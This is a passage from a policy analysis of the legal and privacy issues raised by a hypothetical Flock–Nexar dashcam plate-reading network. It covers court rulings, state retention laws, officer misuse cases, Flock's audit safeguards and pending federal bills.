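But several of the arguments for fixed cameras don't fit a dashcam. Lewis wrote that "a person must actively pass by one of the cameras" before the system collects anything, but a dashcam can record a parked car while its owner is asleep. Norfolk relied on cameras that photograph cars only at known places on public roads, many of them busy intersections, whereas cars with Nexar dashcams also drive past homes. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* defines a plate reader as "a fixed camera system" and notes that city councils typically approve them. A camera on an Uber driver's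 windshield is neither fixed nor approved by a city council.

Drivers also could not have planned a route around moving cameras, as they can around some fixed ones. Coin Center's *Flock is different* argues that people can turn off a phone's location tracking but must display a license plate by law, and dashcams would have strengthened that argument. Hill worried that plate readers could become like "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". Nexar's network would have been much too sparse to match that description, but it would have been a step toward it.

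The plan would probably have survived a legal challenge based on Nexar's plate reads alone. A challenge to a month-long search that combined them with reads from Flock's other cameras would have been riskier for Flock, particularly if the results showed where the driver slept. The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* reports that some legal scholars expect *Chatrie* to affect plate readers. If they are right, a few sightings outside a home could matter more than dozens on a freeway.

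### Georgia's statute and stricter states

Georgia's 2018 plate-reader statute lets police collect and search plate data for law-enforcement purposes and keep it for up to 30 months, or longer for an investigation. Getting or using the data for another purpose is an aggravated misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $5,000 fine. The statute mainly covers police agencies and the people who use their data. It would not have required Nexar to get a license, tell the public or ask anyone's permission before reading plates.

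If Nexar reads were kept for 30 months, as Georgia allows, a car that always parks on the quiet street would appear in about 12 of them. Under a 21-day limit, such as Virginia's, the chance of it appearing in two or more would be about 3%. Flock's own limits are much shorter than Georgia's, but they are company policy, which Flock can change.

In July 2025, Virginia cut the usual retention period for plate reads to 21 days, and it allows its police to share Flock data only with other agencies in the state. New Hampshire requires police to delete a read within three minutes unless it matches a wanted plate. A dashcam could have complied with that rule only by checking plates against a list of wanted plates and discarding nearly everything else.

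Most of these limits apply to the police. A 2013 Arkansas law also bars most private plate readers, with exceptions such as parking enforcement, and would have obstructed Nexar much more directly. DRN sued, arguing that the law violated its free speech right to photograph plates in public. The courts dismissed the case without deciding that point, because the officials DRN had sued did not enforce the law. Nexar or Flock could have tried the same argument against any state that banned their dashcams from reading plates.

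### California and the DRN ruling

California's plate-reader law applies to databases built with mobile cameras as well as fixed ones, so it would probably have covered Nexar's reads. But the law is mostly about openness. Operators must protect the data and publish a policy on how they use and share it, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. A state appeals court wrote in February 2026 that the law does not "impose specific restrictions" on how companies use plate data, as reported in 860 AM The Answer's *License plate scans could rev up class actions vs CA parking garages*.

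In that case, *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*, the court let a driver sue a parking garage that had not published a policy. McGuireWoods' *California's Automated License Plate Recognition Law Draws Increased Litigation Exposure* (2026) reports a wave of class actions afterward. Courts can award at least $2,500 to each person harmed by a violation. If Nexar had recorded a million Californians without a proper policy, it could have faced claims of $2.5 billion.

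On July 20, 2026, a different panel ruled for DRN in *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*. Guillermo Mata had objected to the company collecting and storing his license plate data. The court unanimously held that a person cannot sue with no harm beyond "his own subjective belief that his privacy has been invaded", a phrase quoted in Katten's *ALPR Update Recent Developments in ALPR Standing*. According to FindLaw, the judges called the fear "understandable" but said DRN had not directly harmed Mata, who did not allege that it had broken any specific requirement of the law.

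The two decisions are easier to reconcile than Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print* suggests when it calls them a split between appeals panels. The garage had allegedly broken a specific rule, and DRN had not. Together, the decisions would have left Nexar fairly safe in California as long as it published a policy, followed it and kept the data secure.

The last condition might have been the hardest to meet. Coblentz's *California Court Clarifies Standing Under the State's ALPR Law* (2026) notes that the law's legislative history gave misuse and unlawful disclosure as examples of harm. If the storage a hacker accessed in 2025 had also held a plate database, people whose plate reads the hacker saw would have had a much stronger case than Mata's.

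*ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm* (King, 2026) describes the groups' September 10 request for the court to review *Mata*. They argue that the mass collection of plates is itself the harm the law was meant to prevent. If the court agrees, anyone Nexar recorded in California could have grounds to sue, but only if the company also broke one of the law's rules.

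### Officers who misused Flock

In August 2026, the Washington Post reported nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of using the cameras for unauthorized purposes. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that many had tracked current or former partners or relatives. In Georgia, authorities had arrested at least 20 officials for misusing Flock by July 31, according to a headline collected by the Institute for Justice. The two counts probably overlap.

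Savannah's police department fired six employees in August, including four officers. They were accused of looking up friends and family and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. Later that month, three former officers and one other employee faced criminal charges, according to Tagami (2026) in *What is Georgia doing to curb Flock camera misuse by cops?*. Tagami adds that reports of misuse in Georgia rose as more departments began auditing their searches. There are therefore almost certainly more cases than are known, although nobody has a reliable rate per officer or per search.

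Dashcams could have made this kind of misuse more dangerous, because an officer could have learned a former partner's new address from a scan of her parked car's license plate.

Some disputed searches are official police work. In May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said they were worried about her safety. A national dashcam network would have suited such a search well, since the woman could have been anywhere and her car was probably parked for most of the day.

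#### Flock's new safeguards

Flock's changes of August 13, 2026, include an audit tool that all police customers must use by January 1. If it detects unusual searches, it locks the officer out until the department reviews them. Savannah discovered its misuse through an earlier, voluntary version of the tool, which is some evidence that auditing works, but only after the searches had taken place.

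The required case codes should stop some idle searches, perhaps including the one in Oklahoma, but an officer could still enter the number of a real, unrelated case. Robert Frommer, one of the lawyers in the Norfolk appeal, called the changes "window dressing" because police would still decide for themselves whom to search. The ACLU thought the shorter retention period might be a step forward but called the other changes "retreads". Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies police data, said the changes were "better than the opposite" but still wanted judges to check access.

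The audit tool and case codes would have applied to dashcam reads too, because they control the search rather than the camera. But each city sets the new limits on what outside agencies can search for on its own cameras, and it is unclear who would have set them for Nexar's.

### The police case for wider coverage

Police have had successes, including the Brown University case. Norfolk's police have used their cameras to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles leaving the scene of violent crimes. The results are not always as clear as the first reports suggest. Rankin and Lauer mention a former North Carolina officer whom police tracked and arrested over alleged threats to attack a festival in Louisiana. A grand jury later declined to bring charges.

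The Los Angeles audit offers better numbers. Police there recovered 1.6 stolen cars per million reads. At that rate, Nexar's estimated 30 million monthly reads in Georgia would lead to about 48 recovered cars a month. Misreads and overlap with Flock's fixed cameras would lower the number, but a parked stolen car is more likely than a moving one to still be there when police arrive. Recovering a few dozen cars a month in one state would be a real benefit, though police would have found some of them anyway.

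Broader claims about crime are harder to support. Flock claimed in 2024 that its technology helps solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States, but an academic who had overseen the study behind that claim later told 404 Media that he had concerns about the study. Even an accurate count of cases in which police used Flock would not show how many they would have solved without it. Tokson notes that defenders of plate readers also cite research suggesting that the cameras reduce car theft. Thieves may stay away from a camera they can see on a pole, but they would not know which passing cars were reading plates, so this research can't be applied directly to Nexar.

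Requiring a warrant for historical searches would have kept most of that benefit, because police could still have used hot-list alerts to find stolen cars.

### Congress and Georgia

A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee examined Flock on September 23, 2026, in a hearing titled *Always Watching*. Senators of both parties expressed alarm. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, and the heads of other surveillance companies declined to testify, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026).

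Lindsey Isaacs of Florida told the senators that she had spent 13 days in jail over a crash that killed three people. In *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*, Figueroa (2026) reports that a Flock camera had recorded her Dodge Durango about three miles from the crash. Her car was black, but a witness had described a maroon one. Prosecutors dropped the charges. Nothing in her account suggests that the camera misread her plate. Police drew the wrong conclusion from her car being nearby, and cameras on many more streets would record more innocent drivers near crimes.

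Ross Teeple, an Arizona sheriff, said he ended his Flock contract partly because he could recognize people in images the company had told him were too poor for that. The same concern would apply more strongly to dashcams, which film from street level and often pass close to pedestrians.

House members have introduced at least four bills, and the Institute for Justice has published a model law. None was written for dashcams, and they vary widely in scope.

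| Proposal | Main restriction | Effect on Nexar's dashcams |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Burchett's bill | Federal agencies could not buy or operate plate-tracking systems | Would keep federal agencies from buying access, but not local police |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi's bill | States would risk some transportation funds unless they banned plate readers for most uses | Could stop the plan if the state bans covered private cameras |
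| Thomas Massie's bill | No federal money for the cameras or their data, except for tolls and border security | Would block federal grants for access, but not local money |
| Keith Self's bill | Limits on federal funds, and a warrant for federal use of state or local Flock data | Might miss cameras that belong to drivers |
| Institute for Justice model law | In most cases, a warrant for historical location data | Would probably cover the reads, whoever owned the camera |

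The model law fits a private network best because it regulates what officials obtain. Bills that cover only government-owned cameras, or federal spending on them, would still allow a company to use cameras that drivers have already bought. Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice told the senators that the model law would not stop police from finding a missing child or a stolen car.

Other action in Washington has been preliminary. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, opened an investigation of Flock in August. Shortly before the hearing, Senators Katie Britt of Alabama and Raphael Warnock of Georgia wrote to the Justice Department asking for safeguards against misuse.

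In Georgia, State Senator John Albers, who chairs the Senate Public Safety Committee, said in August that he was joining a task force to consider whether the state needs a new law. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027. Albers spoke mainly about abuses by police, and tougher penalties for those would put no new limits on Nexar's drivers collecting plates.
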